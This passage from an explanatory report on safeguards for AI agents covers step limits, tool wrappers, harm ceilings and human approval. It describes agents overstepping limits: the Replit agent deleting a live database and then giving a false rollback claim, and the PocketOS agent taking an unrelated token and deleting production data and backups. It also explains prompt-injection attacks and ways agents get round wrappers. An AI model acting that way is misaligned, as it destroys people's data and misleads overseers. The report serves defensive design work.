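ROPE does better on tasks that need replanning. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, it reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%, while the number of tasks the agent completed fell from 28 to 22 out of 60. With DRIFT and the same model, the agent completed 11. ROPE's result is the most promising of the group, but three of its five developers had also worked on AgentDyn, so a test by another team on different tasks would be useful. Ma and colleagues leave out attacks that do harm without a tool call, such as a planted lie that the agent repeats to the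 user.

Li and colleagues instructed the agents not to ask the user for confirmation. A deployed agent could ask a person about the unexpected login page, so the completion rates may be too pessimistic for companies that have someone to answer.

The models in the table are also old. Li and colleagues chose them because the standard attack text is probably in newer models' training data. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to the defence, standard attacks on the more recent DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a defence. PIGuard stopped all of these standard attacks, but it lowered completion from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adapted attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Newer models are harder to deceive, but an attacker who can send the shop a hundred emails can succeed even with a low success rate per email.

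Specific requests also help. On AutoDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user had specified everything, and 66.7% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to the agent. Planted text has fewer decisions to influence when the agent is told to pay a $120 invoice to a named supplier than when it is told to deal with whatever is in the inbox.

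### What a step limit adds

The attack on the agent with the full API took three calls, one of which transferred the $4,000, so a limit of ten steps would not have stopped it.

Rashidi (2026) tested step limits in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*. GPT-4o-mini received 20 office tasks, each designed around three tools, with an instruction planted in one tool's result. When the instruction was in the first tool's result, the attack succeeded in 12 of 20 runs with a limit of three turns, 12 with a limit of five and 13 with a limit of seven. (One diagram in the paper gives a much lower figure for the limit of three, but the detailed results consistently show 12.) In a typical successful attack, the agent read an email thread in its first step and emailed the attacker in its second. Only a limit of one step would have prevented this, and it would have made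 the agent useless for most of the work.

The choice of model mattered much more. Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out a planted instruction, but in nine of the 20 runs with the instruction in the first tool result, it called no tools and so never saw the instruction. With only 20 tasks, the true success rate for GPT-4o-mini could be from about 39% to 78%, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the limit. A large effect is unlikely, because in the individual runs the attacks were over before any of the limits applied.

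A limit can reduce how much outside text an agent reads. In Rashidi's experiment, attack success fell to 20% when the planted text was in the second tool's result and 10% when it was in the third, mainly because the agent often finished before reaching it. If one outside document in 100 contains a planted instruction, an agent that reads ten documents has about a 10% chance of encountering at least one, and an agent that reads 100 has a 63% chance. If a company splits one long run into ten short ones, the agent still reads the same 100 documents, but an instruction encountered in one run can't affect the other runs, provided that each starts with a fresh history.

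There is little evidence on how attack success changes in longer runs. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that develop over several turns and argues that they are more effective than a single planted instruction, because the attacker can adapt to what the agent does. In one example, planted text on a web page sends the agent to an inbox, a message there sends it to the attacker's page, and that page presents the harmful action as the way to fix an error. A tight step limit might end the run before the last stage. It wouldn't stop another attack in the benchmark, which plants a false user preference in the agent's long-term memory, because the preference takes effect in a later run, after the step count has reset.

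Limits are most useful against attacks that need many actions, and the wrapper determines how many actions an attack needs. If a tool returns one customer record per call and the harness allows ten tool calls, a deceived agent can leak at most ten records in a run. If the tool returns the whole list, one call can leak all of it. Ten calls to a tool that refunds up to $50 put at most $500 at risk. These maximums hold only if the limit counts tool calls, not steps. OWASP classes limits on the rate of actions as a way to reduce damage, not to prevent an attack. Rate limits give people more time to notice that something is wrong.

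### How wrappers fail

A wrapper can fail because a check doesn't test what its developer intended. Suppose the shop's tool should read only files in a folder called `orders`, and it checks that each file's path begins with that word. Files in a neighbouring folder called `orders-private` would pass the check. A shortcut inside `orders` may also lead to a file outside it. To avoid both problems, the tool has to find the file's actual location and then compare complete folder names.

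Wrappers around a command line are particularly hard to get right. One of OWASP's examples is a tool that should run a single shell command but doesn't properly block others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly warn that even when an agent may use only certain commands, careless handling of the arguments can still let an attacker run any code. OWASP recommends replacing such a tool with one that does the specific job, such as writing a file, so that an attacker has no general command to misuse.

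A wrapper can also have too many rights even when its checks work correctly. OWASP describes a tool that should read only the current user's documents but connects to the document store with an account that can open everyone's. If a planted instruction leads the agent to request a colleague's salary review, the store returns the file because the account has permission to open it. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program with broad rights that someone with fewer rights can misuse. The usual remedy is to connect with the user's own rights, so that the store refuses the request even if the wrapper has a bug. This is less useful when the user is an administrator, because the agent then has an administrator's rights.

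Some harmful results come from calls that are individually harmless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that may only find and move files. Planted text could lead it to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. The support agent would have the same weakness if it could read staff notes about a customer and also write replies, because it could put the notes in a reply. A wrapper that checks one call at a time would allow both leaks.

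The developer can prevent this by making one call depend on another. For example, the harness could withhold the reply tool once the agent has read staff notes, or require an employee to approve the reply. The IBM agent that could query sales data and search the web, but not combine the two, had this kind of restriction. Policies that track where a value came from are more precise, since they can block a reply that contains the notes and allow one that doesn't. They work well for an account number that the agent has to copy exactly, but are much harder to apply to a paragraph the model has rewritten.

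A wrapper can't limit an agent that has another way into the same system. The agents in Bechard and colleagues' experiment got around a lack of suitable tools by creating scripts on the ServiceNow server. Similarly, if the shop's agent can run shell commands on the computer where the refund function runs, it may be able to read the payments key from the function's settings and call the API directly, bypassing the $50 ceiling. The wrapper needs to run under a separate account or on another machine, where the agent can't read its files. Blocking the agent's network access to the payments company also helps, because the agent then can't use a key it finds elsewhere.

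### The Replit deletion

Agents have also destroyed data without any attacker. In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post that quotes the magazine Fast Company, reports that the agent deleted a database of executive contacts after Lemkin had worked with it for nine days. The agent then gave him false information about the damage. In posts from the time, reproduced by LatestLY (2025), Lemkin first repeated the agent's claim that a rollback was impossible and later reported that the rollback had worked.

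Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted production data while in development, and that this "should never be possible". According to Fortune (2025), Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode in which the agent can't change the code. He also acknowledged the complaints about the "code freeze", a period when nobody is supposed to make changes.

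A wrapper would very probably have prevented this. If the agent's database tool had connected only to a development copy, the same command would have deleted only test data. Replit's separation of the databases has this effect and doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. A planning-only mode likewise enforces a freeze by removing the tools that make changes.

A step limit would probably not have helped. A single command can delete a database, and over nine days of work the step counter would have restarted many times. A checkpoint before each deletion might have worked, but only if the person approving the deletion could see that the command would affect the live database.

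The false claim about the rollback was a separate failure. An agent's account of what it deleted, and whether the data can be restored, is model output and can be wrong. Someone dealing with a deletion should check the platform's own backup tools before accepting that the data is gone.

### The PocketOS deletion

A similar deletion in April 2026 involved a credential that allowed far more than its owner realised. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. He wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the company's production database and all of its volume-level backups with one API call to Railway, the company's hosting provider. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the deletion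 to 24 April.

By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete production volumes. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, which didn't require confirmation. This also deleted the volume's backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

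The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* cautions that some details come from the chatbot's own explanation of what it did, and reports that the company eventually recovered the data. The agent's reasons are the least reliable part of the story. They also matter less for prevention than the token's permissions and the location of the backups, which don't depend on why the agent acted.

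Even if Cursor had offered the agent only a safe staging tool that wrapped Railway's API, the agent could still have found the token in the file and called the API directly. The wrapper would have worked only if the agent had also run in a sandbox that contained no production credentials or couldn't connect to Railway.

A step limit would have been even less useful. The agent needed only a few steps to find the token and one to use it, and a coding agent couldn't do its normal work under a limit low enough to prevent that. A limit of one destructive call per run would also have allowed the deletion.

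The simplest protection would have been a token that could only manage domains. The agent could still have found it and tried to delete the volume, but Railway would have refused the request. If the provider doesn't offer such tokens, the company has to keep the powerful token somewhere the agent can't read, and keep a backup that the same token can't delete.

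## Matching the limits to the harm an action can do

How many steps an agent can safely take alone depends mostly on how much harm each step can do, which a company can estimate before it deploys the agent. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's database with one call, while an agent whose only harmful tool is the $50 refund function needs ten calls to lose $500.

### The worst loss in one run

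Suppose the harness allows at most *n*ᵢ calls to tool *i* in a run, and one call to that tool can do at most *h*ᵢ of harm. The worst loss in an unattended run is then at most

*L* = *n*₁*h*₁ + *n*₂*h*₂ + *n*₃*h*₃ + …

For ten steps of one refund call each, the maximum loss is 10 × $50, or $500. The real loss would usually be much smaller, because the function also won't refund more than the customer paid. The $500 limit holds however the model behaves, even if an attacker controls every call, as long as the harness and the wrapper work.

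If the harness limits only the total number of calls, the agent could use them all on its most harmful tool. Separate limits for each tool reduce the maximum harm without shortening the run. Suppose the agent can issue refunds of up to $50 and vouchers worth $15. With at most two refunds and three vouchers per run, the worst loss is $145, and the agent can still take ten steps.

At 1,000 runs a day, a limit of $500 a run allows a loss of $500,000 a day. An accident that large is unlikely, but a trick that works in one run may work in all of them, and customers can share it online. So the shop also needs ceilings that cover many runs. If the agent normally refunds about $2,000 a day, a daily ceiling of $5,000 leaves room for busy days and cuts the worst case by 99%. A ceiling of $100 per customer keeps a single account from using up the day's allowance. Staff handle refunds beyond either ceiling.

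The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum bank transfer equal to the base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The hardware also stores the employees' bank details and keeps them hidden from the agent. Payroll suits this method because the company knows in advance roughly what the total should be.

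### Where the bound fails

Some harm is hard to measure in money. The support agent's reply tool costs nothing when it sends an apology, but it could also send one customer's address to another. In its study of agents, Anthropic found that some of the riskier uses involved retrieving patients' medical records, and a disclosure can't be undone once the wrong person has read the record. A company can put a pessimistic monetary figure on such a disclosure, or leave it out of the total and require approval instead.

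The formula also adds up the harm of each call separately, so it underestimates the harm of calls that are much worse together, such as reading staff notes and then replying to the customer. Other systems can multiply the harm too. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent invents a stock figure and later steps order far too much or too little. Writing the wrong figure does almost no harm by itself, but the harm per call has to include the resulting orders, which may cost thousands of dollars.

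The bound is least useful for an agent with one very broad tool. If the agent can run any shell command, a single call could destroy everything its account is able to destroy, so a limit of two calls is practically no safer than a limit of ten. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped the commands, which a low step limit could easily have let through. The account's permissions and the company's backups are what limit the loss from such an agent.

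### How long a run each action allows

The same formula can be used the other way round. If the company decides how much it can afford to lose in a run, dividing that amount by the harm per call gives the number of calls the agent may make without approval. Here the shop accepts a loss of $200 a run:

| Action | Greatest harm per call | Calls without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's own order | Close to $0 | As many as time and cost allow |
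| Issue a voucher | $15 | 13 |
| Make a refund | $50 | 4 |
| Cancel a wholesale order | $600 | None |
| Delete a customer's account | No clear price | None |

Each row assumes the agent uses no other harmful tool. An agent that can issue both vouchers and refunds must split the $200 between them, for example as six vouchers and two refunds.

An agent can have long runs for work that only reads data or is reversible, but it needs short runs or an approval for anything irreversible. Even a reversible action can do lasting harm before someone notices a mistake. A shop can correct a wrong price in seconds, but it may have to honour orders placed during the six hours before anyone noticed. An agent that changes prices therefore needs a check within minutes, even though every change is easy to undo.

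Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, used a similar rule for its own IT requests. According to IMDA, the company scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

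Dayos says that the agent saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates, so it shows that the rule is workable but not that it is safe. The first group also looks too broad. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor can copy files long before the next two-weekly audit, and correcting the reset won't undo that.

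The rule fits the incidents described earlier fairly well. It would have required approval before the PocketOS and Replit deletions and before the DN42 agent rented its machines, and it would have allowed the accounting agent only a few paid calls. In the PocketOS case, though, the hosting provider would have had to enforce the approval, because the agent called the provider directly.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions may also be practical, because agents may take them rarely enough. Anthropic sampled almost a million tool calls from customers' agents, and Claude classified 0.8% of them as irreversible, though it could not always tell real actions from tests. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a run of 100 calls would contain fewer than one on average, and 45% of such runs would contain none. The rate also varies widely between jobs. Nearly half of the sampled calls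 were for software engineering, while an agent that answers customers sends an irreversible email in almost every run.

### Counting steps or watching for the action

Suppose a run has 100 steps, one of which is irreversible, and nobody knows in advance which one. If a person reviews the work after every ten steps, the run needs ten reviews, and the reviewer discovers a bad irreversible action between four and five steps too late, on average. If the irreversible action itself triggers the review, the run needs only one, and the person can stop the action before the agent takes it.

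The triggered checkpoint has a different weakness in that it can miss wasted work. If the agent misunderstands the task in step 3 and then makes 90 reversible edits, nothing triggers a review until the work is finished. A review after ten steps would have saved 80 wasted steps, the benefit measured in the earlier checkpoint calculation. It therefore makes sense to base approvals on the type of action and also keep a step limit, probably a fairly high one, to reduce wasted work.

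A triggered checkpoint also depends on recognising the dangerous action. IMDA describes how Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, does this with rules for each type of tool. Reading files needs no approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, and approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. For example, it might ask again if a developer approved a command that downloads documentation and the new version also writes an unexpected file.

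Claude Code combines fixed rules with a second model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reads and searches run immediately, as do edits inside the project, because a person can review those edits in version control. The second model, a classifier, checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. It treats a chain of commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents. The harness also suspends any permission broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as a user's standing approval for all Python programs.

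The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that its tools return. The agent's arguments for a dangerous command therefore can't influence the classifier, and text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. A separate check scans what the agent reads for planted instructions.

The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, which the classifier treated as permission to overwrite the shared history. A fixed rule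 against overwriting history would have blocked this overwrite, but it would also block a user who wanted the history overwritten.

Claude Code limits how many times an agent can be refused. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, the harness returns to asking the user, or ends the run if no user is present. An agent can make 500 harmless edits without approaching this limit, but will reach it quickly if it keeps trying forbidden actions. This is a sensible replacement for a low step limit as a security measure, but a budget is still needed because an agent can waste money on permitted actions.

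### How well people check

Having an agent stop every few steps for approval helps only if the person approving pays attention. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in its earlier engineering post. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that people approve without reading. In a more revealing controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

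The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught six that it missed, so requiring both would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in this result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose from a bad command, although they knew that someone was evaluating their work. Even if they had blocked three times the 13.6% that they did, they would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

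These figures greatly reduce the benefit estimated in the earlier checkpoint calculation. There, reviewers missed a fifth of the bad segments, and reviewing every ten steps raised success on a 50-step task from 36% to 80%. If reviewers instead miss 86% of bad segments, the same rate at which the testers missed dangerous commands, success rises only to 41%. People may well be better at reviewing ten steps of work than at approving one command. But a team that relies on frequent reviews should measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch before it counts the reviews as a safeguard.

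Frequent interruptions also take time, and users can take longer to notice a request than to read it. Suppose an agent needs ten minutes for a task and stops six times for approval. The task takes 11 minutes if the user answers each request in ten seconds, but 40 if the user is doing something else and takes five minutes to notice each one. Anthropic reports that business users of the automated check complete about 25% more code changes, but these users chose to switch it on, so they may have been more productive to begin with.

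Many users respond to interruptions by turning off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all requests switched off. A strict approval rule that users bypass can easily leave a company with less protection than a looser rule they accept.

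### Why supervision may get worse with practice

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this is more than a problem of tired users, because "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's request properly, a person has to understand the task as an expert would, follow the agent's plan and foresee what the action will do. But a person whose agent does the work gets less practice at it. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the better an automated system works, the less prepared its operators are when it fails.

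They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train the next model on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will reward confident, skimmable summaries, which make careful review even harder.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. In Anthropic's test, the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the requests added up, which fits the claim about fatigue within a session. The test can't show whether people lose skill over months. For that, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into other kinds of automation and AI assistance, and on users' own accounts. They present the training loop as a risk but do not show that it has happened.

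Mitchell and colleagues answer three possible objections. They argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong too and people rarely study each one closely. They consider it unproven that better-aligned models will make supervision unnecessary, and point out that the ratings used to align models would come from the same tired reviewers.

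Several of the proposed remedies concern when to place checkpoints. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all of its changes together, so that the reviewer sees how they fit. Software can check whatever needs no judgement before the reviewer looks at it. Consequential actions require explicit verification first, and the reviewer may choose between alternatives instead of accepting or rejecting a single one. Fixed step counts suit this approach badly, because step ten is as likely to fall in the middle of a unit of work as at the end.

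Claude Code's users seem to engage more with larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the difference must come from plans being more open to disagreement. Still, a person can correct a misunderstanding in a plan before the agent acts.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers notice. This is much better evidence than the approval rate, which may be high because the agent is good or because nobody is reading. With 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 90% should find about 18, and one who catches 14% should find about three. If a reviewer does poorly, the company can give them a break or assign someone else. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results in performance reviews.

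### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code provides some evidence on how supervision changes in practice. It measures the length of turns. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts, so it can contain many steps. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

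The increase was smooth even when new models came out. Anthropic reasonably infers that better models were not the only cause. It also infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, relying in part on the company's internal use, where success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Neither trend measures how much damage agents did in the longer runs. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

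Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action.

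These findings are more hopeful than Mitchell and colleagues' view, but they aren't conclusive. People who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. Not all interruptions are safety checks, either. In 32% of them, people supplied missing context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. On Anthropic's API, humans were involved in 67% of tool calls for the most complex tasks, which are harder to supervise, compared with 87% for the simplest. Claude Code is also used mostly for software, which is easier to check than most work.

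By August 2026, Anthropic had made the automated check the default for individual and small-team subscriptions. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 19% of attacks using planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without Auto-review and 5.8% with it. Anthropic's check made much less difference for recent Claude models, which were harder to deceive. Attacks on them succeeded 0.09% of the time without the check and never with it. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which could change its result.

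### What official guidance recommends

The most cautious official advice comes from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They say a person should approve actions where a mistake would cause serious harm, such as system resets, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They also say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

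The agencies also recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks, but they do not specify a number of steps. They treat narrow interfaces as part of a gradual rollout, in which an organisation starts with restricted APIs or a sandbox and expands the agent's access as evaluations support it. Until standards mature, they favour reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

Singapore introduced its framework for agentic AI in January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. It distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides its own steps. A wrapper restricts the action-space, while approvals and fixed procedures restrict autonomy.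 IMDA recommends requiring approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, or when an agent behaves unusually, for example by choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action.

IMDA prefers limits in code to instructions in a prompt, for the same reasons as the developers at IBM. It also considers continuous human supervision of every workflow impractical at scale. It advises companies to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few rejections and fast responses can both indicate that reviewers have stopped reading. In its case study of Cyber Sierra, which automates answers to security questionnaires, the harness ends the agent's run if its answer fails two quality checks after three rounds of revision.

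The US standards agency, NIST, is further behind on agents. In 2025 it proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to several kinds of AI, including systems with one or several agents, but the draft it released in January 2026 covers predictive AI. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, after an executive order changed the government's terminology. NIST has also asked for comments on how to secure agents, including limits on their deployment. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), almost all respondents, including Amazon and Microsoft, wanted additions to the existing frameworks instead of a new one.

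The guidance is largely consistent on least privilege and on approval before irreversible actions, but less so on routine approvals. Anthropic argues in its autonomy study that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". On 11 August 2026, four days after Anthropic announced its new default, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to an incident by advising individuals to have a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions. The two positions overlap, since Anthropic still tells users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

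### Should limits loosen as models improve?

One argument for loosening limits is that a cap suited to an agent that fails half of its long runs stops mostly good work once the agent completes nine in ten. Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than many companies assume, so replacing some of it with an automated check can improve safety and save time. In their official guidance, the six agencies recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages. As safeguards improve, Dayos plans to reconsider some of the actions it now bars its agent from taking.

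The case for keeping limits starts from the fact that better models still fail. If a model fails a tenth as often but a company runs it a hundred times as much, the company has ten times as many failures. If Bainbridge was right, people are also less ready to deal with them. A more capable agent may also be better at getting around obstacles. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent met a login error and began searching files for other credentials, much as the PocketOS agent did.

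Testing can't easily show that a serious failure is rare enough to ignore. If an agent completes 1,000 test runs without one, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which is three failures a day at 1,000 runs a day. If the agent can lose at most $500 a run, those failures would cost up to $1,500 a day, which a large shop might accept. But an agent that can delete the customer database could do so on the first day.

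Much of the disagreement goes away if we consider the two controls separately. A company's expected loss is the number of runs, times the chance that a run fails, times the harm a failed run does. A better model lowers the chance of failure, which is a good reason to allow more steps for reading and reversible work. But it doesn't by itself justify giving the agent permission to delete a database, because the harm from a deletion would be just as large.

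A harm ceiling also costs money, and a company can use its own records to review where to set it. Suppose staff check every refund between $50 and $100, with an average of $75, and find that the agent was wrong in 0.5% of them. Each check prevents an average loss of about 38 cents. If a check costs $3 in staff time, raising the per-refund ceiling from $50 to $100 saves money. But the 0.5% comes from ordinary customers, and an attacker who finds a way to deceive the agent could make it wrong every time. The company can raise the per-refund ceiling on this evidence, but it should keep the daily ceiling at $5,000 to limit the day's losses if that error rate turns out to be wrong.
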